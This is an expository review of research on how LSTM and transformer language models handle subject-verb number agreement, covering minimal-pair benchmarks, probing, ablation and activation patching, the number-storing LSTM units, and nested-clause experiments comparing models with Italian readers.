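# Subject-verb agreement and syntactic processing mechanisms in language models

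## Subject-verb agreement as a test of language models

Subject-verb agreement requires a verb to match its subject. In English, this mostly means matching in number in the present tense, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". Linguists commonly cite number agreement as evidence that people build sentences out of nested phrases rather than treating them as plain strings of words. Since 2016, researchers have used it to test whether the same is true of neural language models, which assign a probability to each possible next word in a text.

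An English verb takes its number from the head of its subject, however many words come between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the subject is "the keys to the cabinet" and its head is "keys", which "to the cabinet" modifies, so the verb is plural. A rule that matched the verb to the most recent noun, "cabinet", would wrongly produce "is". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) used this sentence to set out the problem in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*. A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the head and the verb and differs from the head in number, is called an attractor. People also make agreement errors because of attractors. English puts no limit on the material between subject and verb, so an n-gram model, which predicts each word from a fixed number of preceding words, cannot capture the dependency in general.

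### How the test is scored

The experimenter gives the model the words "The keys to the cabinet", reads off the probabilities of two continuations, and counts the item as correct if

P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet).

The singular and plural verb forms may both have low probabilities, since many other words could follow, so the test considers only which is higher. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The sentences made with the two forms are a minimal pair, meaning they differ only in the property under test. Many current models split some words into pieces, or tokens, which slightly complicates the comparison. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested models that represent "admire" as one token and "admires" as two, and added the log-probabilities of the pieces before comparing the forms.

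A variant compares whole sentences. A sentence's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The grammatical sentence should have the higher total. This method can handle contrasts that involve more than one word, but it lets the words after the verb affect the score. A model may give "The cats are numerous" the higher total only because "are numerous" is more common than "is numerous". In *BLiMP*, Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) compared the methods and found broadly similar results on average. One exception was Transformer-XL, an early transformer model, which did much worse on subject-verb agreement with whole-sentence scoring.

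### The behavioural studies

Linzen and colleagues drew about 1.35 million agreement problems from English Wikipedia, each a sentence cut off just before a present-tense verb. Using 9% of them, they trained a small LSTM (long short-term memory network, a type of recurrent network) explicitly to answer "singular" or "plural". It erred on only 0.83% of the test problems, but a baseline network that received only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, erred on only 4.2%. Most sentences are simple and the verb is often right next to its subject, so most agreement in running text requires hardly any syntax.

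The full network handled attractors much better than the noun-only network. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the full network's error rate rose to 6.5% for singular subjects and 5.4% for plural ones, while the noun-only network's reached 46.4%. With four attractors, the full network's error rate was still only 17.6%.

When the same kind of LSTM was trained only to predict the next word, as language models are, its error rate rose to 6.78% overall, and it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. A far larger language model from Google, with about a billion parameters, erred on 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone is not a sufficient training signal for learning agreement.

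Two papers overturned that conclusion about two years later. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) trained larger and more carefully tuned LSTMs on word prediction and tested them on the same Wikipedia sentences. The resulting model performed nearly as well as the network that Linzen and colleagues had trained explicitly on number. *LSTMs Can Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies Well, But Modeling Structure Makes Them Better* (Kuncoro, Dyer and colleagues, 2018) used the same diagnostic and also found that LSTMs learn these dependencies if they have enough capacity. Performance improved further when syntax determined the model's architecture, but not when the model was merely given syntactic information.

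Gulordava and colleagues also wanted to remove meaning as a clue. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) explains that in a sentence about dogs in a neighbourhood park that bark, a model could find the subject because parks do not bark. To prevent this, Gulordava and colleagues took sentences from treebanks (corpora with syntactic annotation) and replaced every content word with a random word of the same part of speech and inflection. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The LSTM chose the right form 81.0% of the time on the English originals and 74.1% on the nonsense versions. In Italian it scored 92.1% and 85.5%, while Italian speakers scored 94.5% and 88.4% on the same task. A 5-gram model scored 43.4% on the English nonsense, which is below chance. The Italian comparison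 is more reliable because it uses 119 sentences in eight constructions, while the English figures rest on 41 original sentences in two.

Because natural text contains few hard sentences, Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates for *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*. Their LSTM followed the settings of Gulordava and colleagues' LSTM but did much worse. It scored 94% on simple sentences such as "The author laughs" and 57% on sentences such as "The farmer near the parents smiles", where people scored 85%. Marvin and Linzen suggest that their sentences are syntactically harder than those in the small treebank.

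All of these results concern recurrent networks. Transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models, looked unpromising at first. In a 2018 comparison by Tran and colleagues, an attention-only model made three times as many agreement errors as an LSTM. In *Assessing BERT's Syntactic Abilities*, Goldberg (2019) expected similar results from BERT, a transformer that Google had released the year before, and was surprised by how well it did. BERT predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides, so he masked the verb and compared the scores of its two forms. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT was right in 96 to 97% of cases, whether the sentence had one attractor or four. On the English nonsense sentences, the smaller version scored 83% and the larger 80%. Goldberg warns against comparing these results directly with those of the LSTMs, because BERT had more training data and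 could use the words after the verb. He also had to discard some items, including the Wikipedia and nonsense sentences with "is" or "are", because the words after those verbs often reveal whether the verb is singular or plural.

BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, made such tests routine. It consists of 67 sets of 1,000 template-generated pairs, and six of the sets test subject-verb agreement. On those six, Warstadt and colleagues report accuracies of 60.3% for a 5-gram model, 80.1% for an LSTM, 76.0% for Transformer-XL, 89.0% for GPT-2 (OpenAI's model of 2019) and 90.9% for individual human judges. GPT-2's average was close to the human one, but an attractor lowered its accuracy by 22 points. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticizes the templates for often producing implausible sentences with little structural variety.

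These accuracies are out of date. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes subject-verb agreement only as a control, on the ground that current models already handle it well. Its results can be checked against MultiBLiMP, a benchmark that extends agreement pairs to 101 languages. Michaelov and Arnett are more cautious. They write that models learn simple agreement early in training, and even in languages with little text, but that performance still drops when an attractor intervenes. Their own experiments use small models, with at most 410 million parameters, so the size of the drop there doesn't show how large it would be in the largest systems.

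### Why accuracy does not settle the question

A model can pass the test without anything like a grammatical analysis. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports other researchers' objection to the results on nonsense sentences, which is that the networks may simply "percolate the number of the first noun in a sentence to all verbs". Attractor sentences can fail to expose this shortcut. In "The keys to the cabinet", the first noun is the subject, so a model that follows the first noun will choose the correct verb, while a model that follows the nearest noun will not.

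Marvin and Linzen's templates help separate the two because they include every combination of singular and plural for the two nouns. A rule that always picks the wrong noun is therefore still right half the time, when both nouns have the same number. The table compares the calculated score for each rule on this design with the percentages that Marvin and Linzen measured for their LSTM and for people, and those that Goldberg measured for the smaller BERT on most of the same pairs.

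| Position of the verb | Example | First-noun rule | Nearest-noun rule | LSTM | BERT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The author *laughs* | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 96 |
| In a complement clause | The bankers knew the officer *smiles* | 50 | 100 | 99 | 83 | 93 |
| After a prepositional phrase | The farmer near the parents *smiles* | 100 | 50 | 57 | 85 | 85 |
| After a subject relative clause | The officers that love the skater *smile* | 100 | 50 | 56 | 84 | 88 |
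| After an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents love *swims* | 100 | 50 | 50 | 89 | 85 |
| Inside an object relative clause | The farmer that the parents *love* swims | 50 | 100 | 84 | 95 | 78 |

Marvin and Linzen point out that the LSTM cannot be using the first-noun rule, because it scores 99% on complement clauses. Its scores are closer to the nearest-noun column, but its 50% average after object relative clauses combines very different results. For sentences with an animate subject, it scored 83% when both nouns were singular, 51% with a singular subject and a plural attractor, 18% with a plural subject and a singular attractor, and 50% when both were plural. A pure nearest-noun rule would give 100%, 0%, 0% and 100%. The observed pattern looks more like attraction combined with a general bias towards singular verbs.

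BERT stays above 80% in every row, which neither rule could do alone. However, a slightly more complex rule might come close. "Take the nearest noun, but skip any that follows a preposition or the word *that*" gives the right answer in five of the six rows without parsing the sentence. Michaelov and Arnett observed shortcuts in transformers during training. In an early phase, the models nearly always favored "is" over "are", whatever the subject, and in a later phase the verb tended to match the noun just before it.

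New test sentences can eliminate one shortcut at a time, but nobody can list all the possible shortcuts in advance. Warstadt and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-2 reached its BLiMP score without an abstract concept of number, but they add that ruling this out would take other forms of evidence. Researchers can look for such evidence in the model's computation. If they can find where a model stores the number of "keys", and how that information reaches the verb, they can test whether the route depends on the noun's position or on its role as subject. This work also reuses the old test sentences. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025), for instance, uses BLiMP and the sentences of Linzen and Gulordava to look for the units that respond to agreement in seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

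### The parts of a model

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a single state, a vector of numbers *h*. It computes each new state from the old state and the current word *x*, so that *h*ₜ = *f*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ), and predicts the next word from the new state. That one vector must therefore still encode that "keys" is plural after the network has processed "to", "the" and "cabinet".

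A transformer keeps a separate vector for every token, called the residual stream at that position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and two kinds of component in each layer add to it.

- An attention head compares the current position with the others open to it, gives each a weight, and copies in a weighted mixture of information from them. In models that generate text, such as GPT-2, a head can draw only on the current and earlier positions, whereas BERT's heads also draw on later ones.
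- An MLP neuron works within one position. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector scaled by the outcome.

GPT-2 predicts the word after "The keys to the cabinet" from the residual stream at "cabinet". The information that "keys" is plural originates three positions earlier, and only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must carry it to "cabinet".

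The last step turns the agreement test into a single number. Let *r* be the final vector at "cabinet", after the model has normalised it, and let each word in the vocabulary have an output vector *u*. The score, or logit, of a word is the dot product of *r* and *u*, plus a constant in some models, and the model converts the logits into probabilities. Leaving the constant aside,

log [P(are) / P(is)] = *r* · (*u*_are − *u*_is).

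This is the logit difference, which is positive when the model gets the item right. Because *r* is a sum of contributions from many components, researchers can measure how much each one pushes the model towards "are" or "is".

### Reading information out and testing its use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers its components produce as it processes a text. To probe for grammatical number, one could record the vector at "cabinet" for thousands of sentences with singular and plural subjects and fit a logistic regression to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy on new sentences means that the subject's number can be recovered from that vector. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) applies probing to BLiMP in models from Pythia-14m (14 million parameters) to Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion). Probing alone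 cannot show that a model uses the information a probe finds, because a vector can contain information that doesn't affect the output. A powerful enough probe may also predict the subject's number from other clues, such as the identity of the words.

Researchers can test whether a model depends on a component by intervening on it. In ablation, they replace the component's activation with zero, or with its average over many sentences, and measure how the model's performance changes. Linzen and colleagues plotted the activity of their network's 50 units and noticed one that consistently stored the number of the main subject. The plot shows only a correlation. Setting that unit to zero and rerunning the attractor sentences would test whether the network depends on it. However, accuracy might drop for reasons that have little to do with number, because the unit may never be zero in normal operation.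 If accuracy doesn't drop, the network may still normally use the unit, because another component may take over its function when it is ablated.

Activation patching makes a narrower change. It needs two sentences that differ in the property of interest, such as "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias", a pair that *Beyond Patching* (2026) adapts from BLiMP. The first sentence needs a plural verb and the second a singular one. Researchers run the model on the singular version and save its activations. They then run it on the plural version, replacing the output of one component, say a single attention head at the last word, with the saved value. If the logit difference moves towards the singular verb, that head carries information that distinguishes the two sentences and that the rest of the model uses to predict the verb. If nothing changes, either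 the head carries no such information or another component acts as a backup. Because the noun and its determiner change together, the result does not show which word the head's information came from. A pair such as "The student" and "The students" removes that ambiguity.

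## How LSTM language models carry number from subject to verb

A recurrent network's state changes with every new word. The LSTM adds a memory that can protect a stored value, such as the number of a subject, from these changes. Most of what researchers know about how LSTMs carry number comes from one English model, with two layers of 650 units each, that Gulordava and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text in 2018. Transformers have since become the dominant language models, which *xLSTM* (2024) attributes partly to the LSTM's limited storage. But *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) counts the search for number agreement in these older networks among the earliest work on mechanisms inside language models.

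### The memory cell and its gates

Each LSTM unit has a memory cell that holds one number, *C*. At every word the unit updates it:

*C*ₜ = *f*ₜ *C*ₜ₋₁ + *i*ₜ *C̃*ₜ.

*C̃*ₜ is the candidate, a new value between −1 and 1. The forget gate *f*ₜ and the input gate *i*ₜ both lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old value stays, so a forget gate near 1 means that the unit remembers. The input gate sets how much of the candidate the unit adds. A third gate, the output gate *o*ₜ, sets how much of the cell's content the unit passes on to the rest of the network:

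*h*ₜ = *o*ₜ tanh(*C*ₜ).

The network recomputes all three gates at every word. For the forget gate the formula is

*f*ₜ = σ(*W* *x*ₜ + *V* *h*ₜ₋₁ + *b*),

where *x*ₜ is the layer's input for the current word, *h*ₜ₋₁ contains the previous outputs of all the units in the layer, *W*, *V* and *b* are learned, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because of the term *V* *h*ₜ₋₁, the output of one unit can open or close the gates of another.

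Suppose a unit stores a singular subject by writing −1 into its cell, and three more words follow, each with a candidate of +1. If the forget gate *f* = 0.98 and the input gate *i* = 0.02, the first of these words changes the cell to 0.98 × (−1) + 0.02 × 1 = −0.96, and the next two change it to −0.92 and −0.88, so the subject's number survives. If *f* = *i* = 0.5, the first word changes the cell to 0 and the number is lost. A unit that carries number to the verb must therefore open its input gate at the subject, close it for the nouns that follow, and keep its forget gate near 1 until the verb.

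### Two units that store number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched Gulordava's LSTM for units that carry number. They generated sentences from templates, 600 for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and measured how often the model preferred the right verb form. Then they set each of the 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and repeated the test. Only removing unit 776 or unit 988, both in the second layer, consistently brought accuracy close to chance on sentences with an attractor.

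The table gives accuracy in percent. A dash means that the reduction was smaller than 10%.

| Sentence | Intact model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy *greets* | 100 | – | – |
| The boys *greet* | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately *greets* | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys openly and deliberately *greet* | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car *greets* | 99.2 | – | – |
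| The boy near the cars *greets* | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car *greet* | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars *greet* | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |

Lakretz and colleagues call unit 776 the plural unit and unit 988 the singular unit, because each affected agreement only with subjects of that number. On the Wikipedia sentences of Linzen and colleagues, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect. Those sentences mix many constructions, and the role of unit 988 appeared only in the controlled templates.

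The recorded gate values largely match the worked example. When a subject of the right number appears, the unit's input gate opens and its cell takes a strongly negative value. The input gate then closes, and the forget gate stays high until the verb. Unlike in the example, the input gate stays slightly open for the word just after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that this helps with compound nouns such as "car keys", where the second noun determines the number. At the verb, the stored value affects the scores of verb forms through the unit's output weights. Unit 988 has negative weights to singular verb forms, so its negative value raises their scores.

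*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports the same gate behaviour in 19 of 20 Italian LSTMs, so the arrangement isn't specific to one training run. However, the mechanism fails on some nested clauses.

### Units that follow the last noun

Removing either unit did little harm when the verb came directly after its subject, so the LSTM must also store number elsewhere. To find out how, Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier to read the subject's number from all the other cells when the subject appears. They then applied it unchanged to the later words of sentences with an attractor.

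The classifier worked for several words, but at the attractor its AUC (1 for perfect discrimination, 0.5 for guessing) fell to zero, meaning that it consistently predicted the attractor's number. Classifiers trained on unit 776 or unit 988 alone stayed accurate up to the verb.

Lakretz and colleagues identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Each represents the number of the most recent noun, which is enough for "the boy greets" but misleading in "the boy near the cars greets". Removing all ten at once impaired performance on the easy sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size.

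Lakretz and colleagues observed that units 776 and 988 nearly always held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units may cause some of these errors by interfering with the final choice, but they did not test this.

### Unit 1150 and the timing of the gates

Lakretz and colleagues guessed that other units track the structure of the sentence and set the gates of units 776 and 988 at the right moments. As a proxy for structure, they used tree depth, the number of phrases still open at a word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", depth reaches 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth normally increases with a word's position in the sentence, so they chose a sample of 4,033 words in which the two were uncorrelated. A linear regression on the outputs of all the units then accounted for 85% of the variation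 in depth on new data (*R*² = 0.85).

A small group of units had unusually large weights in this regression. The activity of one of them, unit 1150, was easy to interpret. It rose between the subject and the verb, then dropped sharply right after the verb. This pattern held even when a relative clause with its own verb came in between, and in exceptionally long dependencies with two intervening nouns and verbs.

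Unit 1150 also has exceptionally strong connections to the two number units. Lakretz and colleagues compared the weights from all the units into the gates of 776 and 988, after scaling each weight by the sending unit's maximum activity. These are the values for unit 1150, in standard deviations from the mean:

| Receiving unit | Weight to forget gate | Weight to input gate |
|---|---|---|
| 776 (plural) | +8.1 | −16.2 |
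| 988 (singular) | +11.2 | −7.2 |

While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes both forget gates towards 1 and both input gates towards 0, the setting that preserved the −1 in the worked example. When the unit turns negative at the end of the dependency, the effect reverses and the cells can take a new value. The two number units also inhibit each other. The weights between them are positive, but their activity is negative, so each tends to close the other's gates.

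### Reading the number and correcting it

A year earlier, in *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) had studied the same LSTM with probes called diagnostic classifiers. They trained one for each kind of activation (the cells, the outputs and the three gates) in each layer. Number was easiest to read from the second layer. Averaged over the words of a sentence, the classifier for the second-layer cells was 91% accurate when the LSTM went on to choose the right verb and 65% when it chose the wrong one.

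Giulianelli and colleagues also trained a separate classifier at each word position and tested it at every other position. The classifier trained at the subject did poorly on later words, but those trained on words between the subject and verb worked well at one another's positions. The researchers conclude that the LSTM represents number in one way near the subject and in another, more stable way between the subject and the verb. This fits the later division into short-range and long-range units, although their classifiers used whole layers as input and couldn't identify single units.

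In the sentences that the LSTM got wrong, the classifiers were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. This is hard to reconcile with the observation that units 776 and 988 nearly always hold the right number. The test sentences may explain the difference, since Lakretz and colleagues filled their templates from a pool of 20 nouns, while Giulianelli and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences, whose subjects can be rare or ambiguous words.

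Giulianelli and colleagues then used their classifiers to change the LSTM's state:

1. They stopped the LSTM just after the subject and had the classifiers predict the verb's number from the cells and outputs of both layers.
2. They compared the prediction with the correct answer and calculated how a small change in each activation would reduce the error.
3. They shifted the activations slightly in that direction and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence.

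Accuracy on Gulordava's English test sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4% (about 3 more of the 41 sentences), and on the nonsense versions from 70.7% to 75.6% (about 18 more of 369). The correction hardly affected how well the LSTM predicted the other words. It doesn't make the LSTM a better language model, because the researchers had to supply the right answer. But it does provide causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot, that the classifiers had found directions in the activations that the LSTM uses to choose the verb.

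### Tracing influence along paths

Probes and ablation show where an LSTM encodes number, but they don't trace how it gets from the subject to the verb. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses calculus to trace this path. Let *q* be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. The paper constructs a number-neutral subject by averaging the word vectors of its singular and plural forms, such as "boy" and "boys". It then moves the subject gradually from the neutral vector to the real one and measures how *q* changes.

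By the chain rule, this response is a sum over all the routes by which the subject's vector *x* can affect *q*:

∂*q*/∂*x* = Σ(paths) Π(links on the path) ∂*n*₂/∂*n*₁.

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the two ends of a link, such as the candidate and the cell. A path's influence is the product of the derivatives along its links, averaged over the gradual change.

The same path had the largest positive influence in every sentence type. It enters the first layer through the candidate, passes through that layer's cell and output, and enters the second layer's cell in the same way. It stays in that cell from word to word and leaves through the output when the model predicts the verb. In "the boy greets", it carried 47% of all the positive influence. In sentences like "the boy near the car greets", its share was 10%, still large given 6,946 possible paths. When Lu and colleagues split the second-layer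 cell into its 650 units, units 776 and 988 stood out.

An attractor affects the verb through the same kind of path as the subject, but with the opposite sign and usually less strength. It adds its own contribution rather than weakening the subject's, and the model errs if the attractor's contribution is larger.

To check these results, Lu and colleagues fixed parts of the LSTM at their average activations. On sentences with a prepositional phrase, the baseline model scored 87%. Its score fell to 51% without the subject's main path and rose to 93% without the intervening noun's. With only the subject's main path, it scored 70%. Lu and colleagues conclude that this path accounts for most of the model's number agreement. The gap between 70% and 87% suggests that the thousands of minor paths together still matter.

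### Where the methods disagree

All three methods locate the stored number in the cells of the second layer. Two of them independently identified the same pair of units, but their results differ on what those units do. According to Lu and colleagues, both units contribute with singular and plural subjects alike, even when the verb comes directly after the subject. In the ablation experiment, each unit mattered for only one number, singular or plural, and neither mattered in the simplest sentences.

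The disagreement arises partly because the methods measure different things. Influence measures how much a unit normally contributes, while ablation measures how well the model performs without it. In "the boys greet", unit 776 may contribute to the choice of verb, but the short-range units are enough to produce the right verb without it.

The split between singular and plural needs another explanation. Lu and colleagues point out that ablation treats zero as a neutral state, which it may not be. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, found a second possible reason, that the same LSTM treats singular as a default. They separated what particular words contribute to each prediction from what learned constants, such as *b* in the gate formula, contribute. With only the constants' contribution, the model chose the singular verb in at least 93% of the sentences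 with a prepositional phrase, whatever the subject. With only the subject's contribution, accuracy for plural subjects with a singular attractor rose from 92% to 100%, so the evidence for a plural verb comes from the subject.

The plural verb forms in these tests were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones, so the singular default does not reflect word frequency. The default does help explain an asymmetry in the ablation results. Removing unit 776 lowers accuracy for "the boys near the cars" even though both nouns are plural, while removing unit 988 hardly affects "the boy near the car", because the default and the latest noun both favor the singular. But the default cannot be the whole explanation, because removing unit 988 also lowers accuracy for "the boy openly and deliberately greets", which has no second noun.

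### Whether this is syntactic processing

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the LSTM has learned to use syntactic structure to some extent, and that shallow shortcuts cannot fully explain how it makes verbs agree with their subjects. There is strong evidence that the LSTM stores number, but weaker evidence that syntax controls the storage.

The regression shows that tree depth can be recovered from the units' outputs, but like any probe, it doesn't show that the LSTM uses this information. Depth is also correlated with simpler properties of the sentence. In the example about the cousins, depth rises after the preposition "of" and falls at the verb "are", so a network that only kept track of prepositions and verbs could predict it fairly well. Lakretz and colleagues removed depth's correlation with word position, but not its correlation with prepositions and verbs.

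Their group ablation does test whether the model uses the units with large weights in the regression. They set all these units to zero and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from zeroing 1,000 random sets of the same size. Accuracy fell significantly more than with the random sets on the Wikipedia sentences (*p* = 0.024) and in three of the four template conditions with an attractor. The fourth narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.052). Only the result for sentences like "the boy near the cars greets" (*p* < 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for five comparisons. The paper gives no accuracies for this experiment, so the size of the effect is unclear.

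The group ablation also provides little evidence about unit 1150 in particular. Lakretz and colleagues removed each of 1,300 units one at a time, and removing unit 1150 did not have the drastic effect that removing 776 or 988 did. Other units may compensate when it is missing, or the gates may need less control than its weights suggest. A more direct test would be to reverse its value mid-sentence and check whether the gates of the number units respond.

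The subject is the first noun in every template, so the templates also can't rule out the first-noun shortcut, in which a model holds that noun's number until the main verb. Unit 1150 stays active past the verb of a relative clause, which rules out the simplest version, holding the number until the next verb. But a rule that skips one verb for every word such as "that" could produce the same pattern. A sentence such as "Near the cars the boy greets the guy" would test for the shortcut, because its subject is the second noun.

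Other LSTMs did learn shortcuts of this kind. Linzen and Leonard (2018), in *Distinct patterns of syntactic agreement errors in recurrent networks and humans*, trained networks explicitly to predict a verb's number and tested them on "The lion that the tigers ate" and longer versions such as "The lion that the extremely hungry tigers ate". The verb inside the clause should agree with "tigers", which is always right next to it, but the networks matched it to "lion" more often as the clause got longer. On the main verb, which comes after "ate" and should agree with "lion", they did better as the clause got longer. Linzen and Leonard conclude that the networks treated relative clauses as short and returned to the main subject after a few words.

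The network of Linzen and colleagues, also trained explicitly on number, relied heavily on function words to recognise a clause. With one attractor, its error rate was 9.9% when a word such as "that" introduced the relative clause and 25% when the word was missing, as in "The landmarks this article lists here are". Nobody has shown that unit 1150 depends on the same cues. Comparing its activity in relative clauses with and without "that" would help to show whether it does. The unit's activity lasted through dependencies with two intervening nouns and verbs, which is evidence that it doesn't simply switch off after a few words.

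## Nested clauses in models and in people

If an LSTM carries number over long distances in only one or two units, it should have trouble when two long dependencies are open at the same time. Lakretz and colleagues derived this prediction from the number units of the English LSTM. It applies to sentences such as

The **boys** that the *father* under the tree *watches* **know** the farmers.

The outer pair is "boys" and "know". Between them is a relative clause that contains the inner pair, "father" and "watches". Linguists call this arrangement, with one clause in the middle of another, centre-embedding. The prediction follows from what the units do at each word:

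1. At "boys", the long-range units store a plural, and their input gates close.
2. At "father", the gates are still closed, because the LSTM has not reached "know". Only the short-range units register the singular.
3. At "tree", the short-range units switch to the number of the new noun. It is also singular, so the LSTM may still choose "watches". With "trees" instead, all these units would indicate a plural, and the LSTM should wrongly choose "watch".
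4. At the outer verb, the long-range units still hold the plural from "boys", so the LSTM should correctly choose "know".

The inner pair should therefore be harder, even though its words are closer together. Unit 1150 tends to keep the input gates of both number units closed until the outer verb, so the separate singular unit usually can't store the number of "father" either.

### The number units of an Italian LSTM

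Lakretz and colleagues tested the prediction on an LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. The Italian model handles nested clauses better than the English one. Italian also has a more balanced mix of singular and plural verb forms, whereas English uses a plural form such as "know" as the infinitive and with "I" and "you" as well.

They first checked that the Italian LSTM stores number in a similar way. Removing unit 815 had the largest effect, lowering accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural attractor. The unit takes positive values for plural subjects and negative values for singular ones, so it can store the number of only one noun at a time.

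They trained 19 more Italian LSTMs from different random starting weights and removed units from each model in order of individual effect. For plural subjects with a singular attractor, average accuracy fell to chance after two removals and eventually to about 10%. By then the models nearly always chose the singular verb, which suggests a singular default like the one Jumelet and colleagues found in English.

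The 20 models also store gender in a few units. In "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), the adjective "basso" is masculine to match "ragazzo". Removing three units lowered average accuracy to 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for the reverse. The models showed no default gender. Lakretz and colleagues didn't look for an Italian counterpart of unit 1150, so they assumed that such a unit controls the gates.

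### Two dependencies at once

In the main experiment, Lakretz and colleagues gave the LSTM and 61 Italian-speaking psychology students four types of sentence: short successive, long successive, short nested and long nested. In the successive types, the first subject's verb comes before the second subject. In the nested types, the second subject and its verb come between the first subject and its verb. "Short" and "long" refer only to the distance between the second subject and its verb, which a prepositional phrase increases in the long types. The table summarises the results for sentences whose two subjects differ in number.

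| Type | Example, in translation | LSTM | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short successive | The son says that the boy *loves* | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Long successive | The son says that the friend next to the boy *knows* | Almost no errors | Few errors |
| Short nested | The son that the boy *observes* *avoids* | Both verbs above chance, inner verb worse | More errors on the inner verb |
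| Long nested | The son that the girl next to the fathers *loves* *avoids* | Outer verb above chance, inner verb below chance | More errors on the inner verb, but above chance |

The activity of unit 815 fits these results. In successive sentences, its activity returned to about zero after the first verb, and the unit then stored the number of the second subject. In nested sentences, it held the outer subject's number until the outer verb, even when the inner subject and verb had the opposite number. The unit with the second-largest effect also held the outer number, though less reliably, and the third showed no clear long-range storage. The LSTM therefore had no unit free to store the inner subject's number.

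This is good evidence for the storage account, because the account predicted a failure on sentences that were not used to find the units. The prediction is also unusual, since most explanations based on distance would make the outer pair harder. However, Lakretz and colleagues did not intervene on unit 815 in nested sentences. If its stored value causes the inner errors, reversing that value during the relative clause should change which form of the inner verb the LSTM assigns the higher probability.

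### What the Italian readers did

The students read each sentence one word at a time, at two words per second, and pressed a key if they noticed a violation. Each student read 540 sentences over two sessions. A third were acceptable, a third had a verb of the wrong number, and the rest were fillers, some with other kinds of mistakes. An error meant failing to notice a wrong verb.

In both nested types, the students missed more wrong verbs when the two subjects differed in number. The increase was larger for the inner verb than for the outer one (*p* = 0.02 for short nested sentences and *p* = 0.008 for long ones), as predicted from the LSTM's behaviour. The LSTM also did much worse when the inner dependency was long, but contrary to a further prediction, lengthening it did not significantly increase the effect in people.

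Lakretz and colleagues emphasise that people stayed above chance on the inner verb of long nested sentences, while the LSTM fell below chance. The human result is weak (*p* = 0.028), and they call it marginal. The tasks also differed, since the LSTM had to predict a verb from the preceding words, while the students they tested saw the verb and judged it. A student who lost track of a sentence and answered "incorrect" would have counted as detecting the violation, so a miss rate below 50% does not by itself show that the student had matched the verb to its subject.

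Lakretz and colleagues argue that a lack of data does not explain the LSTM's failure, because it saw more words than a child hears in the first three years of life. That comparison is weak, since the human readers were 23 years old on average and had encountered far more language than a three-year-old. Lakretz and colleagues also allow that the difference between the LSTM and people may be one of degree. The LSTM can track one long dependency, and people may manage two but fail on three.

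### The same test on transformers

Each token in a transformer has its own vector, so a later noun does not overwrite the number of "father". If storage were the only problem, a transformer should do well on the inner verb. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* with sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are". Their English models were four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa, which, like BERT, uses the words on both sides of the verb.

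Without the phrase "near the cabinet", the GPT-2 models made almost no errors on the inner verb. The largest was close to perfect on the outer verb, and the others erred at most 20% of the time. The English LSTM erred more than 20% of the time on the outer verb, regardless of whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural.

Adding a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" made all the GPT-2 models fall below chance on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", where the inner subject is singular and the other two nouns are plural. RoBERTa fell below chance on these sentences and also when singular and plural were swapped. The GPT-2 models and the LSTM stayed above chance on the outer verb, even though it is farther from its subject. Two Italian transformers did so badly on the simpler sentences that their results were uninformative, and Lakretz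 and colleagues suspect that they had too little training.

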